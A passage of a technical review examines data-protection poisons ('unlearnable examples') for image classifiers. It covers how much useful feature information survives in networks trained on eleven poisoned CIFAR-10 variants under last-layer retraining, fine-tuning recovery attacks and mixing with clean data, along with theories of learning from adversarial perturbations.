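Tsoy and Konstantinov also provide a simple piece of accounting. Let $g_p$ and $h_p$ be the feature extractor and head of a network trained on data with a shortcut, $g_c$ and $h_c$ those of a network trained on clean data, and $h'$ a new head fitted to $g_p$ on clean data. If $\mathrm{er}$ is the error rate on clean test images, then

$$\mathrm{er}(h_p,g_p)-\mathrm{er}(h_c,g_c)=\underbrace{\mathrm{er}(h_p,g_p)-\mathrm{er}(h',g_p)}_{\text{a new head repairs this}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{er}(h',g_p)-\mathrm{er}(h_c,g_c)}_{\text{the extractor has lost this}}$$

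If the features of a poisoned network were useless, nearly all of the damage would be in the extractor's share.

### Eleven poisons and an untrained network

At the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues presented the experiment that applied last-layer retraining to unlearnable datasets. They used the eleven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 from their study of linear separability. For each poison they did the following:

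1. Train a ResNet-18 from random parameters for 60 epochs in the ordinary way, and save a copy after every epoch.
2. Freeze the feature extractor of each copy and pass 5,000 clean pictures through it, a random tenth of the original training set.
3. Rescale each of the 512 features to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then fit a logistic regression (a linear classifier of the same form as the head) to the features and their correct labels.
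4. Measure the accuracy of the frozen extractor with its new head on clean test images, and report the best of the saved copies.

A new head fitted to an untrained ResNet-18 reached 35.97% accuracy. Random filters still preserve much of the information in an image, and a linear classifier can use some of it. The clean images account for part of the accuracy in every result, so only accuracy above this random-feature baseline is evidence that the extractor learned something from the poisoned data.

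A ResNet-18 trained on data poisoned with error-maximising noise scored 7.96% on clean test images, compared with 94.37% for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on clean data. Replacing the poisoned network's head with a new one raised its score to 69.99%. The new head therefore recovered 62.0 of the 86.4 points lost to poisoning, so more than two thirds of the harm was in the head's 5,120 weights, out of more than ten million in the network. The remaining 24.4 points probably overstate the harm to the feature extractor, because the new head was trained on 5,000 images and the clean network's head on 50,000.

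The table gives the results for all eleven. "Coloured quadrants" is a class-wise poison that tints each quarter of the picture with a random faint colour.

| Poison | Own head | New head, best epoch | Difference from 35.97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 7.96% | 69.99% | +34.02 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03% | 66.79% | +30.82 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% | +22.76 |
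| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 57.12% | +21.15 |
| Coloured quadrants, class-wise | 10.32% | 48.09% | +12.12 |
| One-pixel, class-wise | 15.35% | 47.70% | +11.73 |
| Linearly separable patches | 25.75% | 43.31% | +7.34 |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.86% | 41.02% | +5.05 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% | +3.59 |
| One-pixel plus error-minimising | 20.11% | 38.98% | +3.01 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% | −1.88 |

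A poisoned classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to what its features contain. Of the eleven poisons, error-maximising noise gives the lowest accuracy in the "own head" column but the most useful features. A data owner who chose a poison by the usual measure, low classifier accuracy, would therefore pick the one that leaves the trainer with the best features.

Liu and colleagues (2026) divide papers in the field by whether the goal is to make accuracy as low as possible or close to random guessing. They prefer the second goal because a very low score can hide real features, as it does with error-maximising noise. But accuracy close to random guessing can also hide useful features. Class-wise random noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.03%, almost exactly the level of guessing, yet a new head on the same kind of network reached 66.79%.

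The results in the lower half of the table are less certain. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues count six poisons that beat the baseline by ten points or more. However, small differences should be discounted because the same baseline is 40% in their plot captions, not 35.97%, and each poison's score is the best of 60 saved copies. They also describe the one-pixel features in an appendix as no better than random ones, although these features score 11.73 points above the baseline in the main results. Perhaps only a few early copies show that gain, but the evidence for the one-pixel poison is clearly weaker than its place in the table suggests. The top four poisons are far enough above either baseline figure that these problems don't affect the conclusion, while the bottom five are so close to the baseline that the test detects little or nothing.

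Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also argue that even these five poisons teach something useful, because the refitted classifier had a lower loss for all eleven poisons than for the untrained network. But the untrained network's loss was 2.379, which is worse than the 2.303 a classifier would get by giving every class the same probability. A classifier that is right 36% of the time can do that badly only by being very confident when it is wrong. Beating such a badly calibrated baseline is weak evidence of useful features, and class-wise error-minimising noise did so despite having lower accuracy than the untrained network.

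The poisons with the lowest recovered accuracy all involve error-minimising noise in some form. In this experiment, networks trained on those poisons come closest to having learned nothing useful. Networks trained on error-maximising, autoregressive, neural tangent or class-wise random noise clearly did learn something useful.

### When the useful features appear

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved the network at every epoch, so they could follow its features through training. The four poisons that permit recovery behaved in two different ways. With error-maximising noise and the neural tangent poison, the features kept improving throughout training, even though the classifier's own accuracy stayed low. The last copy trained on error-maximising noise reached nearly 70% accuracy with a new head, so a trainer could wait until training finished and then replace the head.

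With autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise, the network learned useful features in the first epochs and then lost many of them, at least in a form a linear head can use. Its own accuracy on clean pictures rose early and then collapsed to about chance, and the accuracy of a new linear head trained on its features also declined. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this decline to features of the synthetic noise, which gradually corrupt the feature extractor.

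*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) supports this time course without fitting a new head. It reports that most poisons brought accuracy down to about 10% at the common learning rate of 0.1. With smaller learning rates and early stopping, accuracy peaked much higher for every poison, and it exceeded 60% for class-wise random noise and autoregressive noise, the same two poisons whose features form early. At that peak, the original head evidently still used those features, although it had never seen a clean picture.

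Choosing when to stop training requires clean data, because accuracy on the poisoned pictures rises while clean accuracy falls. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the best epoch by its accuracy on clean test images, so their figures for autoregressive and random noise assume that the trainer can identify that epoch. A trainer with 5,000 clean pictures could hold some back for this, probably without losing much, but a trainer with none would have to guess when to stop.

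The gradient comparison by Liu and colleagues fits the early peak for autoregressive noise but not the rest of the pattern. For the neural tangent poison, similarity to the clean gradient fell from 0.991 in the first epoch to about zero from the fifth onwards, yet the features continued to improve. Robust error-minimising noise had similarities of 0.997 and 0.869 in its first two epochs, but its best copy was only five points above the baseline. Alignment with the clean gradient early in training does not seem to guarantee useful features or to be necessary for their later growth.

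Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found a similar pattern in a small model, a linear classifier with 12 inputs and ten classes trained on artificial data poisoned by the one-pixel method. Its parameters moved towards the best solution at first and then drifted away. The model has no feature extractor, so the result concerns only the order of events in training, but it suggests that the early approach to a good solution is not limited to deep networks.

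### Other networks

A poison might leave useful features in ResNet-18 but not in a network built differently, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test with VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two other convolutional networks, and with a vision transformer, which splits a picture into small squares and learns how they relate. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best new head on each poisoned network and a new head on an untrained network of the same type.

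| Poison | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network (accuracy) | 35.69% | 48.08% | 37.40% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | +29.04 | +23.62 | +31.57 |
| Random noise, class-wise | +36.39 | +14.11 | +18.18 |
| Autoregressive | +1.29 | −7.96 | +23.13 |
| Neural tangent | +20.34 | +13.16 | +23.13 |
| Coloured quadrants, class-wise | +7.60 | +0.57 | +15.20 |
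| One-pixel, class-wise | +3.94 | +3.94 | +18.64 |
| Linearly separable patches | +5.17 | +10.14 | +13.55 |
| Robust error-minimising | +3.44 | −7.49 | +11.70 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | +2.15 | −7.00 | +12.17 |
| One-pixel plus error-minimising | −4.38 | −9.51 | +12.33 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | −5.22 | −11.76 | +7.50 |

Error-maximising noise, class-wise random noise and the neural tangent poison leave useful features in every network. Autoregressive noise does not. A new head gained almost 23 points over the baseline on ResNet-18 and about one on VGG-16, and on GoogLeNet it did worse than on an untrained network. All three are convolutional, so the suitability of this noise for convolutional filters cannot be the whole explanation. (The results for autoregressive noise and the neural tangent poison on the vision transformer are identical to the second decimal, which may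 be a copying error.)

The vision transformer gained accuracy on all eleven poisons, including class-wise error-minimising noise, from which ResNet-18 had seemed to learn nothing useful. The near-zero results for the error-minimising family therefore apply to particular networks and do not show that no network can learn anything useful from the data. The transformer reached only 84.99% when trained on clean CIFAR-10, so the 68.97% it recovered from error-maximising noise is closer to its clean accuracy than ResNet-18's 69.99% is to its own.

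Poisoning worked best for the data owner on GoogLeNet. The network's untrained features support 48.08% accuracy, and training on five of the poisons made them worse. Each figure comes from the best saved checkpoint, so no checkpoint from training on those five poisons matched the untrained network. Training on them discarded information that the random filters had passed on.

### Other datasets

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested four of the poisons on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They again used ResNet-18 and trained the new head on 5,000 clean pictures.

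| Training data | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network, new head) | 32.05% | 8.13% | 3.64% |
| Error-maximising, new head | 87.06% | 44.37% | 20.22% |
| Random noise, class-wise, new head | 27.35% | 47.41% | 23.30% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise, new head | 26.76% | 16.12% | 8.44% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise, new head | 22.48% | 10.32% | 7.88% |
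| Clean pictures, own head | 96.33% | 74.14% | 78.92% |

Error-maximising noise leaves useful features on every dataset, and on SVHN the new head comes within ten points of clean training. Class-wise random noise is less consistent. Its features are the best of the four poisons on both 100-class datasets but worse than random features on SVHN, so a ranking of poisons on CIFAR-10 does not hold for every kind of image.

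Error-minimising noise beats the baseline on CIFAR-100 and on the ImageNet subset, roughly doubling it in three of the four cases. This suggests some learning, but the resulting classifiers are still very poor. The ImageNet results are low for every poison, and it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the extractor. With 100 classes, 5,000 pictures come to about 50 per class, compared with 500 on CIFAR-10, so the new head has less to learn from. The error-minimising perturbations on ImageNet were also allowed twice the usual budget, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues optimised the error-maximising ones less thoroughly to save computing time.

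### Looking for features without a new head

More recently, Liu and colleagues looked for lost features by comparing the gradients that different clean pictures of the same class produce in a trained network. The cosine similarity between these gradients was between about 0.1 and 0.2 for every class after training on clean data, and between 0.27 and 0.73 after training on poisoned data. They took this as evidence that the networks trained on poisoned data had learned less diverse features.

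Gradient similarity and last-layer retraining give conflicting results for error-minimising and error-maximising noise. Averaged over the ten classes, the similarity was about 0.32 for error-minimising noise and 0.37 for error-maximising noise, which suggests that error-maximising noise produces slightly less diverse features. But retraining the last layer recovers far more useful information from those features than from the error-minimising ones. This is probably because the gradients depend on the whole classifier, including its last layer. If a network misclassifies most clean dog pictures in the same way, the gradients from those pictures will point in similar directions, however rich the network's features are.

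Ye and colleagues changed what networks had to predict by training them on Taskonomy, a dataset of pictures labelled for several tasks. A single feature extractor served four tasks: recognising the type of scene, finding key points, estimating depth and dividing the picture into regions. Error-minimising, one-pixel and autoregressive perturbations reduced performance only slightly, and the networks still did well at tasks such as dividing the picture into regions.

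This result is stronger evidence about the pictures than about the features that ordinary poisoned training leaves behind. A perturbation that identifies a picture's class does not show how far away each surface is, so training on the extra labels favours features of the scene itself. Error-minimising noise left almost nothing for a new head to use in a ResNet-18 trained only to classify CIFAR-10, but here the same type of noise did not stop a network from learning when the labels required information that the noise did not contain.

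## How much of the recovered accuracy comes from the clean images?

The feature extractor behind the 69.99% result was trained only on poisoned images, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained its new head on 5,000 clean images with correct labels. If those 5,000 images could produce 70% accuracy without the poisoned network, the result would be much weaker evidence that the poisoned images contain learnable information.

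The random-feature baseline of 35.97% partly addresses this objection by showing that a linear head and the same number of clean images are not enough to explain 69.99%. But a trainer with 5,000 clean images can also use them to train all the other layers, and the baseline doesn't test that.

### Training on the clean images alone

*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on partly poisoned datasets and, for comparison, on only the clean part of each. A network trained on only a clean 10% reached 82.64% accuracy. The paper does not name the dataset or network for this experiment, but the results for full poisoning match those it reports for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 10% is 5,000 pictures. Ordinary training on 5,000 clean pictures therefore beats the best last-layer retraining by more than 12 points.

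The 82.64% is probably somewhat high. In the same experiment, training on clean images alone gave 89.77% accuracy with 40% of the data and 84.30% with 20%. Accuracy therefore fell 5.5 points between 40% and 20% of the data, but only 1.7 points between 20% and 10%. Halving the data usually causes larger drops as data become scarce. The 84.30% is also identical to the figure Huang and colleagues published in 2021, so the series may combine results from different training runs.

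Two other figures are lower. Cai and colleagues got 75.49% from a clean 10% after blurring the pictures with a low-pass filter. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and got only 67.57% from 10% of CIFAR-10. Their training recipe seems weak for such small pictures, since it reached just 84.10% with the whole clean dataset. Only the 82.64% comes from training a network from scratch on unaltered pictures, so it is the fairest comparison of the three despite its problems.

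In practice, last-layer retraining is therefore a poor way to exploit an unlearnable dataset. Someone with 5,000 clean pictures would probably do better to throw away the poisoned ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues present their result partly as a privacy risk, but the comparison weakens that argument when the trainer has that much clean data.

A network that learns its own features from clean images reaches 82.64%, but this weakens the claim that the features learned from poisoned data are useful much less, because it doesn't measure those features. The clean images never changed the feature extractor, and the same procedure on random features does 34 points worse.

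### A class the network never saw

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished network, points to a subtler problem with reading the 34 points as knowledge of the ten classes. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning methods with a linear probe, which is essentially last-layer retraining. They also applied the probe to networks they had trained from the start without the class to be removed.

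On CIFAR-10, a network trained on nine classes never predicted the tenth, but the probe correctly classified 77.35% of the tenth class's images using that network's features. When three classes were left out of the network's training, the probe correctly classified 67.33% of their images. On CIFAR-100, the probe was more accurate on a missing class (85.20%) than on the same class when the network had been trained on it (75.00%).

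Features learned from nine classes of object evidently distinguish the tenth quite well. For example, a network that has learned to detect wheels from images of cars can use that feature to recognize trucks. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that the network learned anything about a particular class from the training data.

The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. Gao and colleagues argue that unlearning methods mostly fail because the probe can still detect the "forgotten" class. For one method, which retrains the network with random labels on that class, the probe scored 92.49% on CIFAR-10. Compared with zero, that score implies the method removed almost nothing, but it is only 15 points above the 77.35% for a network that never saw the class. On CIFAR-100, with one class to forget, all seven methods they tested gave lower probe accuracy than the network that never saw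 that class.

An untrained network is also a weak baseline for poisoned data. A more informative baseline is a network that learned general visual features from something other than the pictures that were poisoned. Those features could come from the perturbations themselves. Error-maximising noise contains features that a network learned from clean CIFAR-10, so a network trained on poisoned data might learn useful features from the noise without learning much from the pictures underneath.

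This caution has limits because the nine-class network had 45,000 clean pictures to learn from, while the poisoned extractor had none. Any useful features the extractor learned must therefore have come from the poisoned dataset. It is unclear whether they came from the pictures or the perturbations, and whether they are specific to the ten classes.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

The objection about clean images is much more serious for a method that uses the clean images to change every layer. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) describe such a method, called a recovery attack, in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*. They use it to argue that data owners need certificates bounding how accurate a network near the poisoned one can be.

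The attack starts from a ResNet-18 with parameters $\hat\theta$, trained on error-minimising noise. The trainer then fine-tunes it on $m$ clean pictures while limiting how far the parameters may move:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_2\le\eta$$

Whenever a training step moves the parameters more than $\eta$ from their starting point, the procedure pulls them back to that distance. Wang and colleagues had in mind federated learning, in which many participants send their networks to a central server, and a network whose parameters have changed a lot might attract attention.

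With 5 to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%. In a later experiment with 20%, it rose from 11.89% to 78.55%, with most of the gain within a distance of $\eta = 1$. That distance is very small, about 0.0003 per parameter if spread evenly over ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters. Wang and colleagues also trained ten networks separately on a poison of their own and found that corresponding parameters differed with a standard deviation of 0.01. If that holds throughout the network, the distance between two such networks is about 33.

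Wang and colleagues lean towards the view that the poisoned network had already learned most of what it needed. They suggest that the shortcuts do not fully hide the relation between images and labels, so a network trained on poisoned data still partly fits clean data.

The attack's main results do not include a network trained on the clean images alone, so they don't support the conclusion. Cai and colleagues report clean-only accuracies of 82.64% with 10% of the data and 84.30% with 20%, and the recovered network is below both. The training recipes differ, so the comparison across papers is rough, but there is no sign that starting from the poisoned network helped.

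The last-layer results support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues used class-wise error-minimising noise in their main experiments, the only one of eleven poisons whose ResNet-18 features did worse than random features. If a new head can't use those features but fine-tuning every layer raises accuracy to nearly 80%, the simplest explanation is that the network learned from the clean images. Earlier layers might still hold useful information that the last layer has lost, and the attack results don't show which explanation is right.

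Wang and colleagues' estimate of the best accuracy available near the poisoned network suggests that the cap does not rule out new learning. They fine-tuned the network on the 10,000 clean *test* pictures and measured its accuracy on those same pictures, which reached 100%. If a network that close to the poisoned one can fit 10,000 pictures perfectly, the cap leaves plenty of room for learning from 5,000.

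The amount recovered also depends on properties of the starting network that have little to do with what it has learned about pictures. An ordinary network trained on Wang and colleagues' own poison recovered to 72.37% with 20% of the clean data. Another network, trained on the same poison but with random noise added to its parameters during training, recovered only from 10.68% to 12.98%. Even fine-tuning on the test pictures raised it only to 15.31%. It had learned to give stable answers under parameter changes far larger than the cap, so small changes had little effect on its answers. The setups differ in other ways too, such as data augmentation, but a capped attack clearly measures how easily a network can be changed as well as what it contains.

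### Adding poisoned images to clean ones

Mixing experiments, like the one by Huang and colleagues with error-minimising noise, measure what the poisoned images add for someone who already has clean ones. Two papers from 2026 extend the test to newer poisons and to a clean share of only 10%.

The table shows accuracy on clean test images, with the gain over the clean 10% in brackets. Cai and colleagues trained from scratch, and Li and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

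| Training data | Cai and colleagues, from scratch | Li and colleagues, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 10% alone | 82.64% | 67.57% |
| With 90% error-minimising | 85.21% (+2.57) | 77.28% (+9.71) |
| With 90% robust error-minimising | – | 79.81% (+12.24) |
| With 90% linearly separable patches | 85.73% (+3.09) | 74.91% (+7.34) |
| With 90% transferable poison | 85.39% (+2.75) | 82.97% (+15.40) |
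| With 90% game-theoretic poison | 83.12% (+0.48) | 74.50% (+6.93) |
| With 90% Wang and colleagues' poison | 85.07% (+2.43) | – |
| With 90% of each paper's own new poison | 82.93% (+0.29) | 71.88% (+4.31) |
| All data clean | 94.66% (+12.02) | 84.10% (+16.53) |

The transferable poison is meant to work across datasets and kinds of training. A generator network produces the game-theoretic poison. Cai and colleagues' new poison spreads its effect over coarse and fine detail so that blurring cannot remove it. Li and colleagues designed their poison to mislead pretrained networks.

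For networks trained from scratch, the poisoned images contribute little. Adding 45,000 of them raises accuracy by about three points at most, compared with 12 points for another 45,000 clean images. The clean-only results for larger shares suggest that the four most helpful poisoned sets in the left-hand column each improve accuracy as much as 5,000 to 10,000 extra clean images would, and that the other two each improve it less than 5,000 would.

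Even these gains are uncertain. When only 10% of the data was poisoned, all six mixtures scored between 94.79% and 95.78%, above the 94.66% for entirely clean data. Replacing clean images with poisoned ones should not improve a network, so differences of about a point probably reflect variation between runs or recipes. The gains of 0.29 and 0.48 points are therefore too small to distinguish from zero. The gains of two to three points are more likely to be real, and they are underestimates if the clean-only figure of 82.64% is too high.

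The pretrained network gives a very different result. In the right-hand column of the table, the mixture with the transferable poison matches the 82.97% that this network reaches on 40,000 clean pictures, so the 45,000 poisoned pictures raise accuracy about as much as 35,000 clean ones would. Li and colleagues describe the increase from mixing as small and conclude that models gain little semantic information from poisoned pictures. That conclusion fits their results when most of the data are clean and there is little left to gain, but it does not fit this result.

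That poison hardly works on the pretrained network, which reaches 82.72% on the poisoned data alone. The game-theoretic poison is much more effective, holding the same network to 23.17%, yet adding those poisoned images to the clean 10% raises accuracy by almost seven points. Li and colleagues' own poison holds the network to 14.40%, and adding its images to the clean 10% still raises accuracy by more than four points. A dataset that seems almost worthless alone can apparently still help a network that also trains on some clean images.

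Part of this gain may come from a difference in the number of training steps. If both networks train for the same number of epochs, the clean-only network, with 5,000 images, takes a tenth as many steps as the other. Li and colleagues fine-tuned with a low learning rate, so their clean-only network may have stopped training too early.

A small gain doesn't prove that information is missing either. A network can use the shortcut to classify the poisoned pictures correctly and learn almost everything else from the clean ones. Cai and colleagues' results with blurring suggest that this happens. Blurring lowers accuracy on fully clean data from 94.66% to 90.41%, but it raises accuracy on the mixture with the game-theoretic poison from 83.12% to 85.78%. Blurring adds no information to the pictures, so presumably it weakened the shortcut and the network learned more from what was left. A mixing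 experiment therefore measures how much information one training procedure extracts from the poisoned pictures, which may be much less than they contain.

### Controls for a decisive test

Most of these uncertainties come from missing comparisons that would be cheap to run on CIFAR-10. A decisive test would use the same clean pictures throughout, repeat the experiment with several random draws of them, and choose stopping points on a separate clean set. It would also need these controls:

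1. **A clean-only network.** Train a ResNet-18 from random parameters on the clean pictures alone, with a recipe tuned for so small a dataset and enough steps to reach its best accuracy.
2. **Other starting points.** Run the same fine-tuning from random parameters, with the same cap if there is one. Do it again from a network trained on unrelated pictures that carry the same perturbations and labels. If that network recovers as well as the poisoned one, the useful features came from the perturbations or from training in general.
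3. **Substitute pictures in the mixture.** Replace the poisoned pictures with equally many unrelated ones carrying the same perturbations and labels. Any gain that survives the replacement did not come from what the original pictures show.
4. **Smaller clean sets.** Repeat everything with 500 clean pictures and with 50.

A network can learn so much from 5,000 clean pictures that any help from the poisoned data is hard to detect. With five pictures per class, a network trained from scratch would learn very little, while a head trained on good existing features might still do fairly well. The most direct measure of the poisoned pictures' contribution would be how many fewer clean pictures a trainer needs to reach a given accuracy when starting from the poisoned network. Wang and colleagues already ran their attack with as little as 1% of the training set, so measuring this would mainly require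 running the same procedure from the other starting points.

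## Why do some poisons permit recovery and others not?

A ResNet-18 trained on error-maximising noise reaches almost 70% accuracy when given a new head. One trained on class-wise error-minimising noise does slightly worse with a new head than an untrained network does. Both poisons keep the network's own accuracy below 15%, so they must damage it in different ways. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that error-maximising noise consists of features that classifiers use, while synthetic noise gradually corrupts features the network has already learned. For error-minimising noise, the usual explanation is that the loss falls so early that the weights hardly change. Only the first of these explanations has direct experimental support.

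### Real features under the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked why faint perturbations fool classifiers at all. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

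$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

They argue that photographs contain many features that meet the first condition but not the second. These features predict the class in new pictures too, but people can't see them and a small perturbation can reverse them. If so, a perturbation that makes a classifier answer "cat" adds real cat features to the picture. They tested this as follows:

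1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to a different one.
3. Perturb the picture slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Give the picture the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the result and test it on clean pictures.

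This training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person. Networks trained on it still classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% after clean training. On Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

With random targets, a picture's visible content is almost unrelated to its label. The perturbation can strengthen visible features slightly, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement showing that this adds little accuracy. The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but better evidence, because the visible content always points to the wrong class. A network that relied on that content would fail on clean pictures, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from the perturbations.

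The fixed-rule dataset is also the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues with the classes renamed. For example, both datasets might perturb every dog picture towards "cat", but the fixed-rule dataset labels it "cat" while the poison keeps the label "dog". The rule pairs the classes one to one, so renaming the ten outputs turns a network trained on one dataset into a network trained on the other. Renaming might therefore raise a poisoned network from below-chance accuracy to something like 44% without changing any weights. The trainer would only need to know the pairing, and could probably work it out from a few clean pictures per class. A new head can do this renaming and also reweight the features, which may be why it recovers more.

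### The theory of learning from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out why this happens in a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and two classes. It trains for an unlimited time on $N$ pictures that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their lists of pixel values have almost no overlap. By an earlier theorem, such a network classifies a new picture $z$ by the sign of

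$$F(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle=\langle w,z\rangle,\qquad w=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\,y_n\,x_n$$

with positive weights $\lambda_n$. In effect the network compares $z$ with every training picture and adds up the results by class. The most effective perturbation of size $\epsilon$ towards a target $t$ is $\eta=\epsilon\,t\,w/\|w\|$. It looks like noise, but it is a weighted sum of the whole training set.

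Now train a new network on the perturbed pictures with the targets $t_n$ as labels. It decides by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n\,t_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\epsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\|w\|}$$

where $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's weights. The left-hand term is what the network learns from the mislabelled pictures, and the right-hand term is the original classifier. If the targets are random, the contributions to the left-hand term largely cancel. With enough pictures the original classifier then determines the answer, except for test pictures that closely resemble a few training pictures.

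The same formula describes a two-class error-maximising poison, in which each picture moves towards the wrong class $-y_n$ but keeps its label $y_n$. If all the weights are equal, the decision depends on the sign of

$$\Big(\frac{\|v\|}{N}-\epsilon\Big)\,\frac{\langle v,z\rangle}{\|v\|},\qquad v=\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_n\,x_n$$

This is the clean classifier multiplied by a number. A large enough $\epsilon$ makes that number negative, so the network always gives the opposite of the clean classifier's answer. The network has lost no information, and reversing its answers repairs it completely.

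That is an illustration, not a proof about real poisons. With $d$ pixel values per picture, the theorem covers perturbations up to a size of roughly $\sqrt{d/N}$, and the reversal happens at about that size. Realistic budgets do not shrink as the dataset grows, so they lie well outside this range. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) later dropped the requirement that pictures be orthogonal and proved a similar result for any data distribution, but still only for wide two-layer networks.

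Kumano and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks mostly agree with the theory. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel gave 77.2% accuracy on clean pictures, and perturbations of only a few pixels gave 54.9%. But when they added the perturbations to random noise instead of natural pictures, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance, while accuracy on handwritten digits was 28% to 33%. They suspect that the gap between noise and natural pictures is too wide. So the perturbations contain usable class features, but on CIFAR-10 a network seems to need natural pictures underneath to learn them.

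### How real the features are

Not every adversarial example contains such features. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not exploit them, and that a network could not learn a good classifier from those examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) turns this into the criterion that if an adversarial sample strongly exploits features of the data, training on it with its target label should give some accuracy on the original test set. A poison made from adversarial examples that do not exploit such features should therefore leave much less for a new head to recover. Checking this prediction would be a good test of the whole explanation.

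Researchers also disagree about what the features are. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features people could identify, and that these partly explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues made pictures that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier and trained networks on them in several ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, supervised training reached 64.5% of the accuracy it reaches with the original pictures. Contrastive learning, which uses no labels, reached only 7.4% of its usual accuracy. They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one type of training.

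This matters less for last-layer retraining than it may seem, because that method is tested on classifying clean pictures. The features work for that purpose, whereas an arbitrary pattern of noise would not. But 70% accuracy does not show that the poisoned network has learned what a cat looks like.

The neural tangent poison may belong with error-maximising noise. Its perturbations also come from differentiating a model of training on the data, and the features a network learns from it also keep improving during training. A simpler explanation is that the poison is weak. ResNet-18 reaches about 41% accuracy with its original head, so it has learned something that carries over to clean pictures. Relabelling the poisoned pictures, as Fowl and colleagues did for their own poison, would help decide between these explanations.

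### How fast the network learns the noise

Autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise are generated from random numbers, so they contain no cat features to reassign. A network trained on pictures with this noise must get its useful features from the pictures themselves, or as a by-product of learning to detect the noise. In their paper on autoregressive noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that a network quickly finds a simple pattern, but may learn a complicated one only after it has extracted useful features from the pictures. How much it learns then depends on how long it takes for the noise to become the easier way to reach a low loss.

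*Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* compares 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 by the first epoch in which ResNet-18's training loss fell below 0.5 and the highest clean accuracy the network reached at any point in 100 epochs. The sooner the loss fell, the lower the peak accuracy. Some of this correlation is almost inevitable, because a network that fits its training set within an epoch or two has had little time to learn anything else.

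Families of similar poisons are more informative because only one property changes. One family uses smooth class-wise patterns made from an $n\times n$ block of low frequencies. As $n$ rose from 2 to 8, networks seemed to learn the patterns more slowly, and peak accuracy tended to rise, reaching 75.96% at $n=8$. Another family gives each image patch a random faint colour. Peak accuracy was 24.51% with four patches, 33.21% with 64, and 66.58% with a separate colour for every pixel, although final accuracy was between 11% and 13% in all three cases. This fits the explanation if fine-grained noise takes longer to learn. But the paper also describes noise with more patches as generally learned faster, with a "sweet spot" at 4 and 16, so the patch results support the explanation less clearly than the low-frequency results do.

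Five of the 25 poisons also appear in the last-layer experiment. The table compares the two studies, which both used ResNet-18 but in separate training runs.

| Poison | Own head, best epoch | Own head, last epoch | New head, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.58% | 11.64% | 66.79% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 57.30% | 8.15% | 69.99% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% | 39.56% |
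| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% | 34.09% |
| Coloured quadrants, class-wise | 24.51% | 11.45% | 48.09% |

For random noise, the new head barely improves on the network's own performance before the noise dominated training. Recovery from this poison is essentially early stopping, and the clean pictures are useful mainly for choosing which epoch to use.

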